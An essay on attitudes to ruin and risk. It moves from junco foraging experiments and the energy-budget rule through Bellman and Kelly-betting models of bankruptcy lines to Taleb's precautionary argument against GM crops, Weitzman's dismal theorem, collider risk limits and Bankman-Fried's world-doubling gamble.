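### Juncos at two feeders

In 1980 the biologist Thomas Caraco and two colleagues offered yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, a choice of two feeders. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* recounts that one feeder always gave the same number of seeds, while the other gave a varying number with the same average. The birds preferred the steady feeder when they could expect to get enough food for the day and the variable one when they could not.

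Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, describes a second study, with four birds of a related species. He first measured how much they needed to eat. At 10°C, with ten hours of light, a junco ate about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight constant. It ate 163 of them in the first hour and a half, so it needed another 602 before dark. Caraco then withheld food for a time before feeding the bird at a fixed rate. After a one-hour fast, 120 seeds an hour would give it 900 by nightfall, more than enough. After a four-hour fast, 60 an hour would give it only 270. A schedule in between would give it 585, close to the 602 it needed.

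In each test, a bird visited both feeders 12 times to learn what they gave and then chose freely 25 times. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one feeder as a preference. In one test the steady feeder gave four seeds, and the other gave one or seven with equal probability. One junco took the steady four seeds 22 times out of 25 when food was ample, and never when it was short.

| Food supply | Preferred the steady feeder | No clear preference | Preferred the variable feeder |
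|---|---|---|---|
| Ample (34 tests) | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Near break-even (30 tests) | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Short (20 tests) | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The ecologist David Stephens formalised the idea in 1981 as the energy-budget rule. A bird should take the steady feeder if it covers the night's need, and the variable one if it does not. Call the average energy reserve at dusk μ, its standard deviation σ and the amount needed to survive the night R. If the reserve follows a bell curve, the chance of surviving depends only on

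(μ − R) / σ

and rises with it. This is Roy's score with the night's need as the disaster level. When μ is above R the score is positive, and a smaller σ makes it larger. When μ is below R the score is negative, and a larger σ brings it closer to zero. Suppose a bird needs 100 seeds and the variable feeder has a standard deviation of 10. If both feeders average 110, the steady one guarantees survival and the variable one gives an 84 per cent chance. If both average 90, the steady one guarantees starvation and the variable one gives a 16 per cent chance of survival.

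### How the rule has held up

Later evidence has been much less favourable than the junco results. In *Risky Theories*, Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) found 24 studies that had changed animals' energy budgets. Among those that varied the amount of food, animals shifted at least partly in the predicted direction in 14, but switched completely from caution to gambling in only eight. Kacelnik and Bateson suspected that the true success rate was lower, because studies that find no effect are harder to publish. Kacelnik and El Mouden counted again in 2013 and found the predicted switch in only 10 of 35 studies, according to Houston and Rosenström's *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (2023).

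The early junco experiments also had a flaw. To keep the birds' food intake at the planned rate, Caraco made the wait after each reward proportional to its size. As Kacelnik and Bateson point out, the variable feeder therefore varied in delay as well as amount, and animals almost always prefer variable delays, whatever their energy budget. That preference alone can't explain why the juncos switched, since the delays also varied when food was ample. But because of the proportional wait, a lucky draw of seven seeds did not raise a bird's hourly intake, so gambling could not help it meet its daily need.

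Gambling could not have helped much even without the wait. The most variable feeders gave either nothing or double the average, so a hungry bird that won every draw would have collected 540 seeds, still short of the 602 it needed to keep its weight constant. A junco can probably survive a night on less, but the birds in these tests still gambled hardest when gambling had little or no chance of getting them what they needed.

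Caraco and colleagues removed the flaw in 1990 by changing the temperature instead of the feeding schedule. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between a feeder that always gave four seeds and one that gave either one or seven with equal probability. At 19°C they preferred the steady feeder. At 1°C, when a bird burns more energy, they preferred the variable one, although Kacelnik and Bateson record the result in the cold as a mixture of gambling and no preference. This experiment is probably the best evidence for the rule.

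Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, defend the rule by arguing that it should matter only near the survival line. In the example above, a bird that averages 110 seeds and needs 100 lowers its chance of survival by 16 percentage points if it chooses the variable feeder. If it averages 130, the same choice lowers its chance by only about a tenth of a point, so natural selection against the mistake would be very weak. Many failures of the rule may occur where the choice barely affects survival. Studies that fail to support the rule also tend to involve larger animals, for which one day's food seldom determines survival.

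This defence is reasonable, but it also weakens the early support for the rule. A well-fed junco on Caraco's schedule was on course for 900 seeds, far more than the 602 it needed, and a hungry one was on course for far less than it needed. If Lim and colleagues are right, the birds should have had weak preferences in both cases and stronger ones near break-even, but they did the opposite. Perhaps juncos follow a rule of thumb, such as gambling when hungry, that serves them well in the wild without requiring them to estimate the odds.

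Weber's law offers another explanation of animals' caution, one that does not involve starvation. Under this law, animals perceive differences in proportion to the amounts involved, so going from four seeds down to one looks like a bigger change than going from four up to seven. An animal that perceives food this way will prefer the steady feeder even when it is in no danger, much as a person with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility prefers a sure sum. Kacelnik and Bateson consider this the only general explanation for why animals avoid variable amounts and seek variable delays. But it can't explain why hunger should reverse a preference, or why pigeons, rats and monkeys have preferred variable amounts in more recent experiments.

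The rule also predicts sequences of choices, which might be a better test. A bird that gambles because it is below the line and then loses falls further below it, so it should gamble again. Houston and Rosenström note that monkeys and people often do the opposite, staying with a risky option after a win and leaving it after a loss. This doesn't fit an animal tracking its distance from starvation.

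### The price of starving

Survival is only part of what natural selection rewards, since an animal that survives but never breeds leaves no descendants. This matters for the claim that no benefit can justify a risk of ruin. Houston and Rosenström describe an animal that needs one amount of food to survive the night and a larger amount to breed as well. Suppose it needs 10 units to survive, which is worth 5 in terms of future offspring, and 14 to survive and breed, which is worth 7. Three feeders all average 12 units:

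- Always 12 units: worth 5
- 10 or 14 units, with equal probability: worth 6 on average
- 8 or 16 units, with equal probability: worth 3.5 on average, because the animal starves half the time

The animal should accept some variability, but not so much that it risks starving. This model can explain why rufous hummingbirds prefer a moderate amount of variability in experiments. But if the middle feeder were missing and breeding brought the total to more than 10, the animal would leave more offspring on average by taking a 50% chance of starving than by playing safe. A high risk of predation makes such gambles more attractive, because an animal that may not live until the next breeding season gives up less by risking its life now.

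In natural selection, therefore, death is a finite loss that enough extra offspring can outweigh. This counts against the idea that evolution must have produced an absolute refusal to risk ruin, but it does not settle what a person should do, because people are not obliged to maximise their number of descendants.

### Cautious when things improve, bold when they worsen

The juncos had only one night to get through. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Yujiao Chen studies a chooser that faces the same two options repeatedly and stops permanently if it reaches a catastrophe. The chooser is risk-neutral, meaning that a point lost counts as much as a point gained.

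The safe option changes the chooser's position by a fixed amount s. The risky one adds w with probability p and otherwise takes away l. Let V(S) be the value of standing S points above the catastrophe, if the chooser makes the best choice at every step from then on. V(S) is the larger of two quantities:

- Safe: s + β × V(S + s)
- Risky: p × [w + β × V(S + w)] + (1 − p) × [−l + β × V(S − l)]

Each option is worth the points it gives now plus β times V, the value of the position it leads to. The discount factor β makes later points count for less. Computer scientists call this a Bellman equation. When S is 0 or below, V is a fixed penalty and the game ends. The chooser's attitude to the catastrophe comes entirely from the V terms.

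In one of Chen's examples, the safe option adds 1 point. The risky option has a 65 per cent chance of adding 24 points and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 5.1. A chooser who looked only one step ahead would always gamble. The best policy is to take the safe option within 30 points of the catastrophe, where one loss would be fatal, and to gamble everywhere else. With β at 0.95, a chooser far from the catastrophe can expect future gains worth about 102 points (5.1 divided by 0.05). A ruined chooser would lose those gains and also incur a penalty of 100 points.

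This makes it harder to detect ruin aversion from a sudden rise in caution. If a shopkeeper becomes much more cautious once a loss would close her shop, she may be giving ruin extra weight, or she may only be counting the profits she would lose by closing, as the chooser does. To show a special dread of ruin, a researcher would have to show that her caution exceeds what those lost profits justify.

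The policy reverses when every option loses on average. In another example, the safe option loses 16 points each time, while the risky one has a 40 per cent chance of gaining 30 and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. Away from the catastrophe, the chooser takes the safe option because its average loss is smaller. Within 16 points of it, the safe option means ruin on the next step, so the chooser gambles, which Chen calls the "hail Mary" effect. Gambling was the best choice in the positions closest to the catastrophe in all 69 worsening environments tested.

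Chen's chooser, like a hungry junco, takes more risk because it wants to avoid ruin. A lucky junco survives the night, but in the worsening environment the chooser is eventually ruined under any policy, and gambling only postpones this. Delay still helps because the discount factor makes a later penalty smaller. An observer who saw only the gambles could easily conclude that neither the chooser nor the bird cared about ruin.

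Prospect theory also predicts caution over gains and gambling over losses, but Chen's model matches it only near the catastrophe. Further away, the chooser in the model does the reverse, gambling when things are improving and taking the safe option when they are worsening. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects chose between imaginary sums that would not have ruined most of them, so the model does not explain their answers unless they behaved as if they were close to a survival line.

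### Where a loss weight of 2.23 comes from

Chen also derives a loss weight, the fall in V after a loss divided by the rise in V after a win. Near the catastrophe it varies, but far away it settles at a value that depends only on the win probability p, the discount factor β and the ratio r of the loss to the gain:

loss weight = (z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z)

where z is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

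β × [p × z + (1 − p) × z^(−r)] = 1

Far from the catastrophe, V is slightly below its ceiling, which was 102 in the growing example. A win moves the chooser further from danger and multiplies the gap between V and its ceiling by z, and a loss multiplies the gap by z^(−r). The second equation sets today's gap equal to the discounted average of tomorrow's possible gaps.

In the growing example, p is 0.65, β is 0.95 and r is 30/24, or 1.25. Trying z = 0.60 gives z^(−1.25) ≈ 1.89, and

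0.95 × (0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 1.89) ≈ 1.00

so z is about 0.60. A win closes 40 per cent of the gap and a loss widens it by 89 per cent. The loss weight is 0.89/0.40, or about 2.23, very close to the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992.

The 2.23 is close to prospect theory's coefficient partly by coincidence of the numbers chosen. It compares a loss of 30 with a gain of 24, whereas the coefficient compares equal amounts. With equal amounts, the formula gives 2.14 at a win probability of 0.65, but 1.55 at 0.55 and 4.34 at 0.80. The weight is always above 1 when the loss is at least as large as the gain and the gamble is the better option on average. Losses weigh more than gains in this model because they bring the chooser closer to the catastrophe, even though the chooser has no built-in tendency to weigh them more.

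This number, 2.23, describes the slope of V, not how people choose. Chen makes a similar distinction and does not claim that the mechanism explains human behaviour. A person with a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 who otherwise took points and probabilities at face value would weigh a gain of 0.65 × 24 = 15.6 against a loss of 2.25 × 0.35 × 30 = 23.6, and would refuse the gamble at any distance from ruin. Chen's chooser accepts it everywhere beyond the first 30 points. Far from the catastrophe, V is so close to its ceiling that its slope hardly affects the choice, so the model does not explain why rich bank clients refuse to risk $500 to win $550.

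It is also unclear how a person would acquire this policy. Chen also trained a program by trial and error, without giving it the odds, and it reproduced the calculated values almost exactly. But it played 500,000 games, starting a new one whenever it reached the catastrophe. People and birds can't learn about starvation that way, though they might acquire something similar through evolution or by learning from the misfortunes of others.

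### A bankruptcy line and the Kelly stake

Chen's chooser gains and loses fixed amounts, whereas *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, by Ling Zhang and colleagues, covers bets that compound, like Peters's coin. A bettor chooses in advance what share of wealth to stake on every bet, aiming for the highest expected logarithm of final wealth. The best choice is the Kelly fraction, which gives the fastest long-run growth, unless there is a bankruptcy line. In that case, betting stops for good once wealth falls to the line, and the bettor is left with some smaller sum.

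In their main example, the bettor makes 50 even-money bets on a coin that lands heads 55 per cent of the time, so the Kelly fraction is 10 per cent. The line is at $100, and a bettor who reaches it is left with $10. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best stake is below the Kelly fraction whenever the bettor could reach the line in the time available. A bettor with $20,000 who stakes 10 per cent and loses all 50 bets still has $103, so the line can't affect this bettor, who should stake the full Kelly fraction. The proof treats betting as continuous, with wealth moving in tiny steps, so some unlucky path always leads to the line.

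The reasoning behind the theorem is short. The line reduces the bettor's expected log wealth by

c × P + m × T

where P is the chance of hitting the line in time, c is the logarithm of the line divided by the leftover sum (2.3 here), m is the growth rate, and T is the average betting time lost, counting zero for bettors who never hit the line. At the Kelly fraction, growth is at its peak, so a slightly smaller stake costs almost no growth. But it reduces both P and T. The bettor can therefore always gain by staking a little less.

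The reduction can be large. Under the formula of Zhang and colleagues, the best stake over very long runs is about 6.8 per cent for a bettor who starts with $272 and 8.3 per cent for one who starts with $739. At the full Kelly stake, the bettor with $272 has a 37 per cent chance of ever falling to $100. Staking 6.8 per cent cuts that chance to about 14 per cent and lowers the growth rate by only about a tenth.

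An economist who didn't know about the line would overestimate this bettor's risk aversion. On the scale from the Copenhagen experiments, where 1 means logarithmic utility, a stake of 6.8 per cent implies a risk aversion of about 1.5, but the bettor's true figure is 1. The apparent figure rises steeply closer to the line, so two people with the same taste for risk could look very different because one is nearer to bankruptcy. This gives some support to Taleb's view that economists mistake the avoidance of ruin for a trait, but only for people who have a line within reach.

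The model probably overstates the risk to a careful bettor, because it fixes the stake in advance, whereas a real bettor can reduce it as the line gets closer. Someone with $272 could set $100 aside and always stake 10 per cent of the rest. The first stake would be $17, or 6.3 per cent of the total. Each loss would take only a tenth of the surplus, so the bettor would never reach the line.

### When hitting the line costs little

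The effect can reverse if bankruptcy is mild. Suppose the line is still at $100 but a bettor who falls below it is left with $90. A bettor with $105 would have $94.50 after losing a 10 per cent stake and about $82 after losing a 22 per cent stake. Both amounts are below the line, so the bettor ends up with $90 either way, and the larger stake offers a bigger win for the same loss. For a single toss, under logarithmic utility, the 10 per cent stake is worth about as much as a certain $103, which is less than the $105 the bettor keeps by not betting, and the 22 per cent stake is worth about $109.

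Zhang and colleagues found that over 50 bets, too, the best fixed stake rises above the Kelly fraction in a narrow range just above the line, if the leftover sum is at least 90 per cent of the line. This can happen only if a single bet can take a bettor so far below the line that the leftover sum is more than they would otherwise have had. When wealth moves in tiny steps, a bettor who reaches the line lands exactly on it and always loses something, so the best stake stays below the Kelly fraction however small that loss is.

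Firms with limited liability are in a similar position, because their owners can lose only what they put in. Together, the two models imply that to predict whether someone close to ruin will be cautious, a researcher also needs to know where the safe option leads and how much that person would lose if ruined.

Neither paper tests its model on people. Chen suggests experiments that vary whether conditions improve or worsen over time. Oprea's survival game already covers the improving case, since players' cash tended to grow, and they guarded it more carefully than was profitable. If the cash tended to shrink instead, a player who wanted to avoid bankruptcy would have reason to gamble near zero, whereas a player who simply disliked risk would not.

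## Bets with everyone at stake: genetically modified crops and the 51 to 49 gamble

When a firm goes bankrupt, its owners lose their investment but the rest of the economy carries on, whereas nobody would be left to carry on if humanity went extinct. Two well-known answers to risks on that scale are almost opposites. Taleb and four co-authors argue that society should refuse any action that might cause such a disaster, however large the benefit. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, held that a consistent utilitarian should care only about the average result, which implies risking the whole world on slightly better than even odds if the prize is a second world.

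### Harm that spreads

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, by Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady and the complex-systems researchers Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam, sets out a rule for public policy. Anyone who proposes an action that might severely harm the whole public must first show with near-certainty that it is safe. The rule is decisive only for harm that spreads through the whole system and cannot be reversed. For local harm, the paper recommends ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It even describes betting the farm as generally a matter of individual preference, which is hard to reconcile with Taleb's statement in *Skin in the Game* that benefits never offset a risk of ruin.

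A bad year can be much worse when harm spreads. Road deaths are mostly independent, so the yearly total stays fairly steady, whereas infections multiply. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) replied to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and his colleagues, who had compared the daily risk of dying from Covid with the risk of a daily drive. For people under 65 in most of the hotspots Ioannidis's team studied, the equivalent drive was between 13 and 101 miles. Even if the two risks were equal for one person, they would be very different for a country. If a thousand more people die than usual, the cause is almost certainly the disease, because deaths from car crashes hardly ever rise by that many at once.

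Taleb and his co-authors consider nuclear power a local risk. An accident can do great damage, but the damage from small-scale use stays regional and researchers have studied it extensively, so cost-benefit analysis is meaningful. They would apply the precautionary rule only if nuclear power grew so large that its dangers stopped being local.

Taleb and his co-authors argue that genetically modified (GM) crops could cause widespread, irreversible harm, for two reasons. Engineered genes can pass to wild plants through cross-breeding, after which nobody can remove them, and almost everyone eats the products. By 2014, GM varieties made up almost 90 per cent of American maize and 94 per cent of soybeans. Traditional breeders changed crops too, but slowly and locally, so a harmful variety would die out before it spread. The lack of observed harm so far doesn't reassure Taleb and his co-authors,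 since someone playing Russian roulette with a many-chambered revolver would also probably survive the first few rounds.

### An infinite cost

They also argue formally against ever making an exception. They measure harm as the amount of destruction multiplied by how long it lasts, so complete destruction that lasts for ever is infinitely bad. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, is still infinite. They say gains are necessarily finite, so no gain can make up for such a risk.

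If extinction counts as an infinite loss, expected losses cannot rank the options. A policy with a 1 in a billion chance of causing extinction has the same infinite expected loss as one with an even chance. Refusing GM crops carries some risk too. A new plant disease might attack staple crops when only genetic engineering could produce resistant varieties in time. However unlikely this is to lead to extinction, the possibility gives refusal an infinite expected loss as well, so the argument provides no reason to refuse. The near-certainty about safety that the rule accepts would not help, because any remaining chance of extinction multiplied by an infinite loss is still infinite.

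The measure also makes too many things infinite. The loss of one beetle species is permanent, but so are some benefits, such as the eradication of smallpox. If permanent gains are infinite as well, permanent harms no longer automatically outweigh them. Even human extinction may be an enormous but finite loss, since the Earth will probably stay habitable for only another billion years or so. The loss would be infinite only if people would otherwise have settled elsewhere and lasted for ever.

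The simplest fix is to drop the infinite cost and choose the option with the lowest probability of ruin, using benefits only to break ties. This is the safety-first rule with extinction as the disaster level. It ranks a 1 in a billion risk as better than an even chance. But it requires estimates of the risk with and without GM crops, whereas Taleb and his co-authors say their approach uses probability theory "without computing probabilities." And as with the farmers, the rule gives no weight to anything above the disaster level, so a difference of 1 in a trillion in the chance of extinction would outweigh any number of lives saved.

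Taleb and his co-authors answer the common objection that nobody who refused every risk could cross the road. They reply that people look before they cross, and that a pedestrian's death doesn't spread to others, so the risk is local. This answer works for pedestrians but not for collective choices, where every option leaves some chance of extinction. For those, they argue that life has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years, so the risk from ordinary activity is practically zero.

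If a small enough risk can count as zero, though, the harm of extinction can't be infinite, because then any risk above zero would matter. Life's survival so far is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if life had ended. Taleb's own roulette story warns against judging a gamble by its survivors. Even without that problem, life would have had a 37 per cent chance of lasting this long if the annual risk of extinction had been 1 in 3 billion.

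### Could GM crops cause ruin?

Even if ruin is not treated as infinitely bad, the principle is still a sensible presumption against gambling with harm that spreads. The case against GM crops then depends on whether they could cause ruin. David Ropeik, who writes about risk, argues in the Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs* that the case is largely speculation, mixed with a few mostly suspect studies by known opponents of GM crops. He adds that none of those studies predicts anything like ruin.

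Another critic, in Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015), objects that GM crops are not a real category. If that is right, the danger depends on the plant and its new trait, not on the technique. Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues, on their project web page *The Precautionary Principle*, say they mean only transgenic organisms, which carry genes transferred by engineers, and that these are in a different risk class from conventionally bred ones.

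Even this narrower category is hard to defend as systemic. Taleb and his co-authors exempt vaccination because they say it lacks systemic risk, yet billions of people receive vaccines, just as billions eat maize. If a risk is systemic whenever almost everyone is exposed to the same product, vaccines qualify too. If the harm must also spread from one person or field to another, eating GM maize does not qualify, and the escape of genes is the only possible systemic risk left.

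Some modified organisms are much more likely to escape than others. Maize can't scatter its own seed and seldom survives long without farmers, although its pollen can reach other maize. An engineered fish that bred in the sea would be much harder to remove. To cause ruin, an escaped gene would also have to do grave harm almost everywhere before anyone could respond, and Taleb and his co-authors don't describe how this might happen. They could reply that a precautionary rule is meant for unknown dangers, but every new vaccine has unknown dangers too.

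The most concrete danger they describe is monoculture, the planting of a single variety over large areas, which they illustrate with the potato famine of the nineteenth century. Those potatoes came from ordinary breeding, and a limit on how much land any one variety may cover would address the danger directly, whether or not the variety was engineered.

They also dispute the benefits of Golden Rice, a variety engineered to supply a precursor of vitamin A to poor people who lack the vitamin. They argue that ordinary vitamin fortification could do the same job, and they compare invoking famine in favour of GM crops to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. Big Think calls this inconsistent, because if no benefit can justify a risk of ruin, the size of the benefit is irrelevant. The point about fortification is still a good one, because anyone should prefer a safer method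 that works equally well, even if they don't treat ruin as infinitely bad.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman also argued that the expected loss can be unlimited, but without assuming that any particular disaster is infinitely bad. Worse disasters are usually less likely, but if the harm grows as fast as the probability shrinks, the expected loss has no upper limit.

Suppose there is a half per cent chance that climate change will at least halve the world's consumption, a quarter per cent chance that it will cut it to a quarter or less, and so on without end, with each further halving half as likely as the one before. For a society whose utility is −1 divided by consumption, each halving is also twice as bad as the one before, so each adds the same amount to the expected loss and the total is infinite. With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, each halving is equally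 bad and the total is finite. Whether the expected loss is infinite therefore depends on both the probabilities and the degree of risk aversion.

How much this society would give up also depends on how bad the worst case can get. If consumption could not fall below 1 per cent of today's level, it would give up about 4.4 per cent of its consumption to remove the risk. If the floor were a millionth of today's level, it would give up about 12 per cent. With no floor, it would give up almost everything. Weitzman (2009), in *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change*, argues that nobody can confidently set a floor, because the evidence on extreme climate change gives only imprecise estimates of the key parameters. Cost-benefit analysis then becomes much less useful.

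William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters, but Nordhaus (2009), *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which fail in a wide range of cases. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* reports one of his examples. The theorem implies that the world would pay $10 trillion to remove a 1 in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike, when it was spending perhaps $4 million a year looking for dangerous asteroids. Paying that much to remove so small a risk implies that civilisation is worth $10^24, or about ten billion years of output at $100 trillion a year, which is roughly ten times as long as the Earth is likely to remain habitable.

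The $4 million is weaker evidence, because it shows what people do about asteroids, not what they should do. People may simply neglect very small probabilities, as Tversky and Kahneman warned. The implied price is the better objection, because it comes from a utility function with no lower limit. Estimates of pandemic deaths have a similar problem. Taleb and colleagues fitted past pandemics to a distribution with an infinite average, and noted the resemblance to Weitzman's theorem. But no pandemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true average is finite.

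The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks that Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities economists should consider when they advise on climate policy. This seems right, and it applies to the debate over GM crops too. Taleb and his co-authors would include dangers that nobody can yet describe, while their critics first want a mechanism by which the harm could happen.

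### How small is small enough?

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of the same until it had consumed the Earth. There were good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. As further evidence, two groups of physicists pointed out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon, or destroying stars at any noticeable rate.

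One group concluded that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's planned ten years was below 1 in 50 million, and called this a safe and stringent limit. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent disagreed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He multiplied the probability by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get 120 expected deaths. No government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. A risk-averse society should consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as killing the expected number of people for certain, so the limit alone was not reassuring.

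The same group also misjudged how risk adds up over time when it said that its result made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. At its limit of 1 in 50 million per decade, the expected number of catastrophes over that period is one, so the limit does not rule out a high chance of destroying the Earth. The second group initially said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin, but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

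Kent stresses that these are upper limits, not estimates, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. He asks what limit would be good enough without relying on the theory. British policy on radioactive waste aimed to keep the yearly risk of accidents that typically kill fewer than ten people below 1 in a million. Scaling this to the whole population gives a limit of about 10^−15 a year, or 1 in a million billion. If future people count as much as present ones, and 10 billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, extinction would mean losing about 10^17 lives. The limit then falls to 10^−22 a year.

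| | Chance of global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Kent's limit, counting future lives | 10^−22 a year |
| Kent's limit, counting only people alive now | 10^−15 a year |
| Collider, most optimistic limit from the Moon's survival | 2 × 10^−12 a year |
| Collider, the "safe and stringent" limit | 2 × 10^−9 a year |
| Extinction by a large asteroid | 10^−9 to 10^−8 a year |

Some people involved in the collider debate suggested that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. Kent doubts this, because unavoidable natural risks don't normally entitle anyone to impose avoidable ones. Few people would accept an industry killing 10,000 unwilling people a year on the grounds that everyone dies anyway.

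Unlike Taleb and his co-authors, Kent accepts that a small chance of a life-saving discovery could offset a small chance of disaster, and he concedes that critics are partly right to say he leaves out the benefits. He answers the objection that his limits would halt progress by saying that scientists had hardly tried to meet them. More theoretical work and a cautious start to the experiments could have considerably lowered the upper bound on the collider's risk.

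A more serious difficulty is that no calculation is reliable to 1 part in 10^22. Even a one-in-a-billion doubt about the theory puts the risk above the limit if disaster would be likely were the theory wrong. Kent's figures are therefore most useful for showing how much a small doubt matters when everyone's life is at stake.

His method also applies to GM crops. Suppose one crop saves 1,000 more lives a year than any alternative. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the crop is worth growing as long as its chance of causing extinction is below 1 in 8 million a year. If we count 10^17 future lives, the chance must be below 1 in 100 trillion. These limits are strict, but evidence about the crop can still change the answer, which it couldn't do if we treated extinction as infinitely bad.

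### Doubling the Earth

Counting every life equally leads to great caution in Kent's sum, because the collider's benefits are tiny compared with 10^17 lives. It has the opposite effect when the prize is as large as the stake. In an interview published in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a Benthamite, a utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt strongly about it. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of losing everything, and asked whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing.

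In the transcript of the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Bankman-Fried first wanted to be sure that the second Earth would be a real addition, not a place people would have colonised anyway. He never plainly said he would play. But when Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, he replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

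After one round, the expected number of worlds is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, and each further round multiplies that number by 1.02. The chance that anything survives ten rounds is 0.51^10, or about 0.12%, because all ten must succeed.

| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Worlds if it does | Average number of worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
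| 20 | 0.00014% | About 1 million | 1.49 |

With linear utility, two worlds are exactly twice as good as one, so only the average outcome matters. Someone who reaches 1,024 worlds faces the same choice as at the start and should gamble again. Stopping after any fixed number of rounds is worse than stopping one round later, but never stopping ends in nothing with probability 1. Under linear utility, each round is therefore worth taking, although there is no best plan for the whole game.

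As in the St Petersburg game, the average in Cowen's game depends on a few extremely lucky outcomes. In Bernoulli's version of the St Petersburg game, the prize doubles as fast as its probability halves, so every possible toss adds half a ducat to the expected value, and a game limited to ten tosses would be worth 5 ducats. In Cowen's game, the average of 1.22 worlds after ten rounds comes entirely from the roughly 1 game in 840 where the player wins every round. A St Petersburg player can lose only the price of the ticket, whereas Cowen's player stakes everything in every round.

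Someone who could stake part of the world would do better to use the Kelly formula, which gives a stake of 2 per cent for a 51 per cent chance at even money. The case for the gamble also depends on knowing the odds precisely. If the true chance of success were 49 per cent, each round would shrink the average outcome by 2 per cent, and nobody could estimate the odds of duplicating a planet that accurately. Bankman-Fried raised this doubt himself, then agreed to set it aside for the hypothetical.

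### A ceiling on value

One way to justify refusing is to value a second world less than the first. Two worlds need only be worth less than about 1.96 times as much as one. Gabriel Cramer's square root rule makes them worth 1.41 times as much, so someone who followed it would refuse. But they would accept a prize of four worlds or more at the same odds, and if every round offered to multiply the world by four, they would keep accepting until everything was gone.

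A person with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would refuse any bet that risked leaving them with nothing. But logarithmic utility does not solve the St Petersburg problem in general. If the prize for a first head on toss n were e raised to the power 2^n, its logarithm would be 2^n and its probability 1/2^n, so every toss would add one unit to the expected utility and the total would again be infinite.

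Bounded utility removes the problem by capping how much any outcome can be worth. Suppose W worlds are worth 100W / (W + 99). One world is worth 1, two are worth 1.98, and no number of worlds is worth more than 100. The table shows what someone with this utility function would do in Cowen's game and in a version where success multiplies the world by ten.

| Value of W worlds | 51% chance to double | 51% chance to multiply by ten |
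|---|---|---|
| W (linear) | Always accept | Always accept |
| Square root of W | Refuse | Always accept |
| Logarithm of W | Refuse | Refuse |
| 100W / (W + 99) (bounded) | Accept twice, stop at 4 worlds | Accept twice, stop at 100 worlds |

A player who sets an upper limit on how much any number of worlds can be worth always stops at some point. Once the worlds they have are worth more than 51 per cent of that limit, keeping them is worth more than a 51 per cent chance of reaching it. The $250 payout limit in Haghani and Dewey's coin game had a similar effect.

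A ceiling on utility conflicts with the utilitarian view that each person's happiness counts equally, because it makes the value of one person's happiness depend on how many other people exist. With the formula above, adding a 101st Earth is worth only a quarter as much as having the first, even though its inhabitants would be just as happy. A ceiling also doesn't guarantee caution. The bounded player in the table accepts a 49 per cent risk of extinction twice, and would reject it only if the ceiling were lower or the value of extra worlds fell more sharply.

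Bounding the loss as well would solve the problem with the argument against GM crops. Extinction would then be very bad but not infinitely bad, so the options could be ranked again. When Cowen asked Bankman-Fried which implications of utilitarianism he could not accept, Bankman-Fried would not name a limit, but he acknowledged that expected value calculations break down once infinite happiness is possible.

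### What FTX's collapse can show

FTX collapsed in November 2022, eight months after the interview appeared. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he received a 25-year sentence. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, and he has since asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

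*Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) quotes a live report of the sentencing, in which Judge Lewis Kaplan described Bankman-Fried as willing to flip a coin over the survival of life on Earth. The appeals court found that Bankman-Fried had reassured FTX customers that their money was safe while spending it on real estate, political contributions and investments, so the collapse of FTX was not the 49 per cent outcome of a favourable bet.

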